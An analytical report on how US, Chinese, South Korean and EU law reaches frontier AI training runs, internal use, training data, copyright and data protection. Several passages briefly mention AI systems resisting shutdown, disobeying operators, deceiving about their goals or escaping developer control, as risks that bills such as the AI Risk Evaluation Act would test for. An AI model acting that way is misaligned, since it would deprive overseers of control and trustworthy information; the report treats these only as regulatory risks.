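Scott Wiener, the bill's author, stressed that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most start-ups. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he preferred a federal law but thought California had to lead because Congress was slow to regulate technology. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, argued that its main contribution was transparency, because the public would know when companies were training models covered by the bill and could examine the safety tests. This may be a little generous, because the bill required companies to publish a protocol but not to announce each run separately.

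The California bill would have imposed a form of liability on developers (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, thought it could harm innovation, while Elon Musk supported it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Anthropic believed the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but still found parts of it concerning or ambiguous.

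These objections were mostly about cost and liability, but any duty that applies before training also has a practical problem, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. An earlier version of the bill had a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, which sometimes meant predicting them before training. A California State Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, and the final bill left it out. The final bill avoided most of the problem by requiring security, a shutdown switch and a testing plan before training, and test results only later.

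### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he did not mention that the bill's duties began before training. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the public could get a false sense of security. Anthropic's figures later showed that he had a point about the threshold, but this is a reason to cover more models, not to drop the duties for large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) calls it a streamlined successor to SB 1047.

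Newsom also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Although he did not present it that way, this objection affects the training trigger, because a law that depends on how people use a model can hardly apply before anyone uses it. Before training, a developer cannot know whether customers will use a general model to summarise emails or to help run a power station.

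The objection makes sense for harms that depend heavily on the setting, such as a biased loan decision. It is much weaker for the harms SB 1047 mainly covered, because a thief can steal the parameters of a model that has no customers, and a model can evade its developer's control during a test.

Newsom's remaining argument was that regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He asked several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to analyse the risks of leading models. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.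 That was slightly overstated at the time, because Biden's reporting duty was still in force, but it was nearly true four months later.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the anniversary of the veto. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The programme would assess the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including "loss-of-control scenarios", in which a system disobeys its operators or resists shutdown, and "scheming behavior", in which it deceives them about its abilities or goals.

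These dangers can arise inside the company, but the bill's central prohibition concerns release. A developer may not "deploy" a system unless it takes part in the programme and hands over the information the department requests. Deploying means giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill would be enforceable only when a company releases a system, so a system used only internally would face no enforcement.

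The text gives the government somewhat more power than that. The fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to a developer that refuses to participate or to provide information, whether or not it has released anything. A "developer" includes a company that takes steps to start a training run. In month 6, the Secretary of Energy could therefore ask the example lab for its code, training data and parameters, and fine it for refusing. The Secretary might also make the request during pre-training, although before day 40 the lab could reply that its system had not yet been trained with 10^26 operations.

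Kwon and Casper's practical objection, that officials must already know which company to ask, is more convincing. The bill does not require developers to register or to announce a run, and outsiders see little sign that an internal system exists. Biden's quarterly reports would have shown officials which companies to ask.

The bill also doesn't require a system to meet any standard in testing, so a developer that cooperates fully may release its system even if the tests suggest that it will escape human control. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing and monitoring of computing hardware. The latest action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

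### An emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give a federal official a way to stop a training run. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a risk framework, and the very largest to hire licensed independent verifiers. Its threshold is again 10^26 operations, but officials could adjust it by rule.

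The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with the possibility of renewal. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, adds that each violation could cost up to $10 million a day and that wilful violations would be crimes. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

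If the example lab received a provisional order on day 40, it could lose more than half of its remaining 80 days of pre-training. A final order could last longer than the rest of the planned run. No law in force in the United States or the EU clearly gives officials the power to issue such orders for an unreleased model.

But the Secretary would first need evidence. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists the bill's main requirements as model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments. The list does not include advance notice of a training run. An auditor working inside the company might raise the alarm, but a smaller developer might not have an auditor.

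The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a future president could not choose a faster procedure or a lower standard of proof on those grounds. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees.

### Federal preemption of state rules

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, addresses state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the bills in Congress matter more than the order.

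Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have blocked for three years any state law that specifically regulated model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states could still have regulated a model's use or deployment. California could therefore have made rules for a model's release but not for its training. The draft would also have led to disputes over whether it blocked SB 53's summaries of internal use, because internal use can be part of development.

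The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. According to PolicyRisk, this would affect risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the people and companies that use AI. Parts of SB 53 may survive because the bill covers only new obligations. But if Congress passed the bill before California adopted Newsom's plan for mandatory testing during training, it would probably block that plan.

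Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, and that it would override state AI laws. If the power to block applied only to releases, the draft could remove state rules on internal use without replacing them.

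## The rules in China and South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It has no research exemption, but it binds only companies that provide AI to others. Article 32, which sets safety duties for the largest models, was partly inspired by SB 1047, a Californian bill that never became law (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). China began regulating generative AI in 2023 and exempts research and internal use more broadly than the EU does.

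### China's exclusion for research and internal use

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its main rules on generative AI together with six other authorities. The order, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), is usually called the Interim Measures in English and took effect on 15 August 2023.

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* applies the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. In ETO AGORA's translation, the Measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that "research, develop, and use" generative AI but have not provided it as a service to that public.

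The Measures do not apply to a Chinese developer until it offers a service to the public. Before then, it can build a model for profit and use it every day to write code for the next model, without showing the scientific purpose that a company needs to rely on the EU's scientific-use exemption.

The first draft, from April 2023, was stricter. The Japanese study *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025) describes it as covering everything from development to the finished service, and the final text as an abrupt turn towards innovation. The law firm Han Kun compares the two versions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (汉坤律师事务所, 2023). The draft's Article 2 covered those who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in China. Like the final text, it mentioned the public, but it named development as a regulated activity and did not exclude anyone. A lab building a product for later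 sale could have feared that the rules applied from its first day of training.

According to 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, also from Han Kun, the authorities changed the article in response to public comments. The three lawyers think the exclusion for development greatly reduced the burden on model builders, while the exclusion for internal use reassured ordinary companies that wanted to use generative AI to make their offices more efficient. The internal-use exclusion applies equally to an office that uses a chatbot to summarise contracts and to a frontier lab whose model designs its own successor.

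The meaning of "public" is also open to some argument after a model is released. A developer that sells a model to a factory for use by the factory's engineers might claim that it provides no service to the public. A Chinese lab that offers its model only to customers abroad also seems to fall outside the Measures, because Article 2 refers to the public within China.

### How China checks training data at filing

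Some of the Measures' requirements concern training. Article 4 calls for effective steps against discrimination when a company designs an algorithm, chooses training data, builds and optimises a model, and provides the service. Article 7, which expressly covers pre-training, requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and work to improve the quality of their training data.

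These duties apply to providers, so a company that never offers a public service does not have them. Once a company offers one, the duties also cover training it finished months earlier, when the Measures did not yet apply to it.

The authorities can check this when the company files its service. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, and the provider of a general chatbot would struggle to show that its service can do neither. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) calls these two procedures the core regulatory requirement for such products. The paper also shows how a missing permit can keep a product from its users. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. The store told developers that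 their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China, citing earlier rules on synthetic content.

TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024) sets out what the assessment should contain. TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A provider can assess itself or hire someone else, and it submits the report with its filing. For training data, the main checks are:

- before collecting data from a source, the provider assesses it, and does not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful;
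- people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass;
- software such as keyword filters inspects at least 10% of the training set, and at least 98% must pass.

The example lab trains on fifty trillion tokens, so the software would have to check about five trillion of them. The 4,000 items that people read would be a tiny fraction of the data. "Harmful" also has a political meaning here, since the Measures prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. The checks on training data do not test for the kind of dangerous abilities that American and European rules on frontier models address.

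A filing rule can still influence a training run a year earlier. If the lab discovered in month 11 that a large source had failed the 5% test, it could not simply delete that source from the finished model and might have to repeat some or all of its 120 days of pre-training. A careful developer would therefore check its sources before day 0. The authorities can also ask a provider about the origin, size and type of its training data when they inspect a running service.

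The filing is a weaker check on how the training was done. The provider draws the samples and may write the report, and officials receive it after the training run is over. In 2025, China turned the requirements into a national standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in *Cybersecurity Technology* and notes that the final version has much more detail on procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter measures are. The standard is also formally only recommended, although a company that ignored it would presumably find the filing process harder.

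### Chinese rules that could reach an unreleased model

The 2025 standard sets requirements for services, so it does not close the gap that Article 2 leaves. The labelling rules in force since September 2025, which concern AI-generated content, do not close it either. A general AI law might close it, but Park thinks China is unlikely to adopt the one that scholars proposed in 2024.

Ethics review comes closest. Since December 2023, China's trial rules on science and technology ethics have required institutions to review certain research projects before they begin. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include the development of algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion, which could include large language models. In August 2025, the government published draft rules that would adapt the system to AI.

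As written, China's rules may require a lab to get approval before it starts training, which is more than any American or European law requires. But a committee inside the institution normally conducts the first review, and it judges a research plan. The lab would not have to test its checkpoints for dangerous abilities or tell the internet regulator when it began using the model internally.

### Who counts as an operator in South Korea

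South Korea's AI Basic Act, which Park calls the AI Framework Act, places its duties on two kinds of "AI business operators". A development operator "develops and provides" AI, and a use operator provides products or services built on AI that a development operator has provided.

The law firm Shin & Kim calls the second kind an "AI deployer", which can mislead readers who know the EU Act. In the EU, a company that screens job applicants with an AI system is a deployer. The Korean Ministry of Science and ICT treats that company as a "user" whom the law protects, and the firm that sold it the software as the operator. Park thinks the ministry has misread the Korean Act and points out that the ministry's guidelines do not bind the courts.

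For a frontier lab, the important words are "develops and provides", which, read literally, require both activities. A start-up that trains a very large model but keeps it private has developed AI without providing it.

### The threshold and the duty to manage risk over the lifecycle

Article 32 applies to AI systems above a compute threshold, which the government's decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. The decree further limits coverage to systems that use state-of-the-art technology and whose risks could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the compute threshold.

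The Act counts cumulative computation and does not mention planned computation. The example lab therefore passes the threshold on day 40, while under California's SB 53 it becomes a frontier developer on day 0.

An operator with such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The ministry's January 2026 guidelines explain how to do this. They cover reasonably foreseeable risks and continuous monitoring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*. Park finds the guidelines' obligations broad and ambiguous.

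In August 2026, the ministry was consulting on a binding notice that would clear up some of this vagueness. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, described the draft in comments asking the ministry to postpone it. The draft would count all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but let developers leave out work that did not materially improve the system's performance. Operators would have to report a safety accident within 24 hours of learning of it, then describe their first response within seven days of that report and the outcome within 15.

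BSA understands the lifecycle to include development and training, and it objects to the consequences for companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The second company brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If its change counts as "substantial", which the draft does not define, it takes on every duty in Article 32, including those for risks that arose in a training run it had no part in. The first company has no Article 32 duties, because its own model was below the threshold. BSA's complaint seems fair. It proposes limiting the second company's duties to the risks its own changes create. California's SB 53 would probably not cover either company.

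The notice may change, because a working group that the ministry launched in March 2026 is reviewing the Act. BSA expects the group to consider whether the compute threshold is still suitable and whether Article 32 should apply to models or to systems.

### Does the Korean Act cover a model in training or internal use?

Whether Article 32 applies to the company seems to depend on what else it sells. If it has never provided AI to anyone, it is not an operator, and the article does not apply to it, however large its model is.

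A company that already sells a chatbot in Korea is an operator because of that product. Article 32 then requires it to ensure the safety of any "AI system" above the threshold, and does not say that the company must be providing that system. The neighbouring articles on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments apply only to an operator that provides, or intends to provide, the AI in question. Legislators evidently knew how to write this limit and left it out of Article 32, which suggests that an established company's internal model could be covered.

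The decree makes that harder to argue for a model still in training, because its second condition, as BSA quotes it, requires that the AI be "built and operated" with state-of-the-art technology. On day 40, nobody is operating the half-trained model in the ordinary sense of the word, but by month 6, when researchers work with it every day, the company is operating it.

The ministry may not want to go that far. Its guideline on high-impact AI, such as systems for hiring or medical care, does not treat a business as a use operator merely because it uses AI internally to develop its own products. The guideline concerns a different part of the Act and covers companies that use AI, not those that train it, but it still suggests that the ministry reads the law narrowly. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* similarly advises US companies to deal with compliance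 at market entry.

So the law arguably covers an established developer's internal use, but probably not its training run. Once Article 32 applies, however, the ministry can rely on the word "lifecycle" to ask what the developer did about risks during training. A lab that had saved its checkpoints could then test them, but it could not undo a theft of the parameters or a dangerous experiment it had failed to prevent.

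### Fines and orders in South Korea

The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. Administrative fines go up to 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a lab that spends $300 million on computing. A company that breaches Article 32 is fined only if it disobeys an order to stop or correct the violation.

The order itself could matter more. If the ministry found that a lab was using a covered model internally and had not assessed its risks, it might order the lab to stop using the model until the lab had assessed them. The lab could reply that it broke the law by failing to assess the risks, not by using the model.

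Fines and investigations are both unlikely soon in South Korea. The science ministry, MSIT, announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. According to Park, the ministry is also holding off on investigations during this time, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. The grace period could end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest.

### If the example lab were in Hangzhou or Seoul

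Suppose the lab starts pre-training on 1 January 2027, as before, but makes its first release in its home country in month 12. The Korean version of the lab already has a chatbot on sale.

| Date | Lab in Hangzhou | Lab in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The Interim Measures do not apply; the project may need an ethics review | The lab is an operator, but the new model is below the threshold |
| Day 40 | No change | The model passes 10^26 FLOP; Article 32 probably does not apply yet |
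| Month 6 | Internal use is excluded | Article 32 arguably applies |
| Month 12 | The lab must assess and file the service, with a report on training data | Article 32 applies if the model meets the other two conditions |

The lab in Hangzhou could use its model internally for years without having to send the internet regulator a notice, a summary or a test result. The authorities have the most influence when the lab first launches a public service, because they can delay the launch until they are satisfied with the filing.

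The lab in Seoul does not need anyone's approval to release its model. Without its chatbot, it would have no duties under Article 32 before month 12. Because it has one, it must decide in month 6 whether to send the ministry a risk assessment for a model that no customer has seen. The grace period may be over by then, but if the lab doesn't send the assessment, it at first risks only an order to comply.

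## Copyright and data protection law on training data

China's internet regulator sees a report on a lab's training data when the lab launches a public service. Copyright and data protection law apply much earlier, because they regulate what a developer does to train a model. EU copyright law gives authors control over the reproduction of their works, including temporary and partial copies. The GDPR covers any "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting and storing it. Both can apply even if the developer never releases the model.

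Training involves a lot of copying. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a developer usually copies works into a data set, formats them and processes them during training and testing. The example lab would do much of this before day 0. If it downloaded 10,000 novels from a pirate site and then cancelled the training run, it would still have made 10,000 copies.

Copyright and data protection laws protect authors and the people described in training data, so they have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. A lab could license all of its training data and still train a model that helps someone build a weapon.

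### Two exceptions for text and data mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works for text and data mining without asking the author. It defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and correlations. Article 3 contains an exception for research, and Article 4 contains one for everybody else.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
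|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the works | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can the rightholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| How long the user may keep copies | As long as research requires, including for checking results, with appropriate security | As long as mining requires |

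To qualify under Article 3, a research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. These conditions make Article 3 harder to misuse than the AI Act's research exemptions, which depend on a model's purpose. A frontier company would normally have to rely on Article 4.

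Together, the two exceptions can still benefit companies. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled a very large list of links to images with descriptions, and downloaded the images to check that the descriptions matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of his pictures, but the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because LAION could rely on Article 3, the law firm Revera reports. Companies have used LAION's list to train commercial image generators. A company that downloads the images makes its own copies, which need their own legal justification, but it doesn't have to find and check billions of pictures itself.

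A Hamburg appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. It thought Article 4 would also have protected LAION, because the picture agency had written its opt-out in ordinary language, which software could not reliably interpret in 2021. The same opt-out might well be valid today, since current language models can read it.

### The first generative AI case at the EU Court of Justice

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers the training of language models. It could first do so in *Like Company v Google*, which a Budapest court referred to it in April 2025. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites and says that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. The judges heard the case in March 2026 and were still deliberating after the Advocate General gave his opinion on 3 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised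 use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, thinks the Court should not answer the questions about training. According to the Court's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasons that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' special right covers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in the articles themselves.

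Szpunar answered the questions anyway, for completeness. In his view, training does involve reproduction, but the Article 4 exception generally permits it. Scholars disagree about whether training involves reproduction. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that it may, while Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google, argue that training as such does not. One point in favour of Szpunar's view is that engineers can hardly train a model on a text without first copying it.

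On the second part, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also applied the "three-step test", which limits all copyright exceptions. An exception must cover a special case, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and not unreasonably harm the rightholder. He concluded that the test does not require a narrower reading of Article 4, but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional. Authors whose work now competes with a chatbot's may find his conclusion hard to accept.

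*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two important limits on the exception. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt, a file listing the pages of a website that crawlers should not visit. He would even accept a sentence in the terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

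The opinion does not bind the judges, although they often follow such opinions.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they must use it to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, "including through state of the art technologies" (quoted in Revera's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). Recital 106 says that this duty applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained, so that companies don't gain an advantage by training in a country with weaker copyright rules.

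Copyright is territorial, however, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy normally governs that copy. The example lab could argue that EU copyright law does not cover copies it made in California, so a policy of complying with EU law need not mention them. Recital 106 clearly contradicts this argument, but a recital cannot override an article. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

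The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 53 specifically requires providers to respect opt-outs, and that this duty would achieve very little if it excluded models trained in the United States. On this view, a lab that ignores a French newspaper's opt-out when training a model in the United States breaches a condition for selling that model in Europe, but does not infringe European copyright. The newspaper could complain to the AI Office, which can fine the lab, but it could not rely on recital 106 to sue in Paris over copies made in California.

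As with China's checks on training data, a lab needs a copyright policy before it collects the data if it plans to release its model in Europe, but not if it plans to keep the model for research or sell it only in America.

Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of the training data. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar pointed to this summary when he considered how rightholders could check whether a developer had respected their opt-outs. The summary is a fairly weak check. Under the Commission's template of July 2025, a large provider names the main public data sets it used and lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. A small site about Lake Balaton, such as Like Company's, would probably not be listed. The provider does not have to list individual works, and it publishes the summary only when it places the model on the market.

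Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and the price of pirated books

American law has no special exception for data mining. Developers rely on "fair use", a general defence under which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market.

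Three authors sued Anthropic in California over its use of books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup divided the company's copying into three parts:

- Copying books to train language models was fair use, because the company used them to build something very different from the books.
- Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. This was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy the company had paid for.
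- Downloading over seven million pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, even if the company later trained on some of them.

Anthropic downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022, so the infringement was complete before the company first released Claude to the public in March 2023. The infringement also did not depend on training, because the company was liable even for library copies of books it never used for training.

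In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, describes the amount as a new ceiling for copyright exposure in AI. The settlement covered about 482,000 books, at roughly $3,100 each. Many of the seven million files were excluded because they were duplicates or did not meet the conditions for joining the case. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a jury could have awarded anything from about $360 million to $72 billion, a risk few companies would take.

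If the same books cost $20 each, Anthropic could have bought them for under $10 million and scanned them lawfully under Alsup's ruling. The settlement cost about 150 times as much, so it is a much better guide to the cost of piracy than to the price of a right to train. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but not the models, and the settlement did not license future training.

Other American judges may see training differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in a similar case, but mainly because the authors had too little evidence that their sales were harmed. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with competing books. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia has since ruled against a legal research start-up that used content from the legal database Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI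 Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed the case did not involve generative AI, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

### Munich and London on whether a model contains copies

If a trained model contains copies of the works, a developer can infringe copyright again every time it copies or distributes the model. Two courts reached opposite conclusions within a week in November 2025 on whether a model contains such copies.

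GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce much of the text. The Munich Regional Court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters are a reproduction, even if they exist only as probabilities. The court accepted that Article 4 can cover the copies a developer makes to prepare a data set, but did not think it covers a complete lyric that stays in the model, because keeping the lyric is not analysis.

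The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information about its use of the lyrics and to pay damages, but did not set the amount. A German court can fine a company up to €250,000 each time it breaks such an order. The judgment was open to appeal, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide the question. Szpunar treats the trained model separately from training, so even if a ruling permits training, the Munich court's reasoning might still hold.

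Getty Images, the picture library, sued Stability AI in London for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and English copyright law does not cover copies made on American servers. The court therefore never decided whether the training was lawful.

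Getty then tried to challenge the same conduct through the finished model, arguing that it was an "infringing copy", which English law prohibits importing into the country. The High Court agreed that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but dismissed the claim because it found that Stable Diffusion's parameters do not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, because some early versions produced images with Getty's watermark.

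Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has taken the copyright claim to the Court of Appeal. If Getty wins, a developer could train a model anywhere but would risk liability when it brought the model to Britain, so copyright would work much like an AI law that applies at release.

The two courts disagree partly because they had different evidence. The example lab's trillion active parameters take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, while its fifty trillion tokens are about 200 terabytes of text. The model therefore cannot hold a word-for-word copy of everything it was trained on, but it can memorise texts that appear many times in the data, such as popular lyrics. A court could sensibly treat a model as containing only the works it can reproduce, although a developer would struggle to list them before training.

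### How the GDPR treats research

The GDPR relaxes certain rules for scientific research, whereas the AI Act exempts it entirely. Under the GDPR, a researcher may reuse data that someone collected for another purpose, keep it for longer and, in some cases, refuse a request to delete it. The researcher must adopt safeguards, such as replacing names with codes where possible, and still needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing the data.

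A frontier lab could try to rely on recital 159 of the GDPR, which defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. But European data protection authorities expect research to follow the methodological and ethical standards of its field, and scraping the web to build a commercial chatbot fits poorly with those standards. Developers have mostly relied instead on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires neither a scientific purpose nor consent.

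The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how to apply the legitimate interest ground in Opinion 28/2024. A developer must meet three conditions. It must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. Finally, the rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest, which depends partly on whether those people could reasonably expect this use. Measures such as removing identifying details or offering an easy way to object can be enough for the developer to meet the third condition.

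The Board also considered whether a model itself contains personal data, much as the Munich and London courts asked whether it contains copies. It concluded that this depends on the model. A developer can call a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant, whether by attacking its parameters or by prompting it. Otherwise, the GDPR continues to apply to the model after training.

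The national authorities can fine a company for unlawful training, up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or ban the processing. The Board says they can also order a developer to erase the data set or the model if milder measures are not enough. An authority could therefore stop the example lab's training run on day 40 if the lab were subject to the GDPR and used personal data unlawfully. The AI Office has no express power to stop the run.

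### The Cologne ruling on Meta

Meta planned to train its models on public posts by European adults on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June 2024 after the Irish data protection authority intervened, then announced that it would start training on 27 May 2025. A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an urgent order to prevent the training.

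The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no equally effective alternative that used less personal data. In the balancing, the court favoured Meta partly because the company used only posts that were already public, removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let users object or make their posts private.

Sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, was a harder problem because the GDPR prohibits its use unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers data that people have made public themselves, so it applied to users who had posted such details about themselves. The court's reasoning was less convincing for people mentioned in other users' posts. It thought the prohibition would apply once such a person asked Meta to remove the data, but most people don't know when a stranger's post mentions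 them.

The ruling came after a quick, provisional examination, so it does not settle the law for other developers. It also does not help a company that scrapes the open web and has no account settings through which people can object.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing much of this approach into the GDPR. The proposal would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to the same balancing and to an unconditional right to object. It would allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to avoid and remove them. Its definition of scientific research would expressly allow commercial aims. These changes are separate from the AI Act amendments that the Commission proposed at the same time, and they need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. The legitimate-interest change would probably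 make less difference than its critics fear, because Opinion 28/2024 and the Cologne court already accept legitimate interest as a legal basis.

### What these laws have changed

Copyright and data protection law most clearly affects which data developers use. Anthropic switched from using pirate libraries to buying and scanning printed books. In 2024, X agreed before the Irish High Court not to train its Grok models on certain posts by European users. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft want to honour a shared robots.txt signal against AI training.

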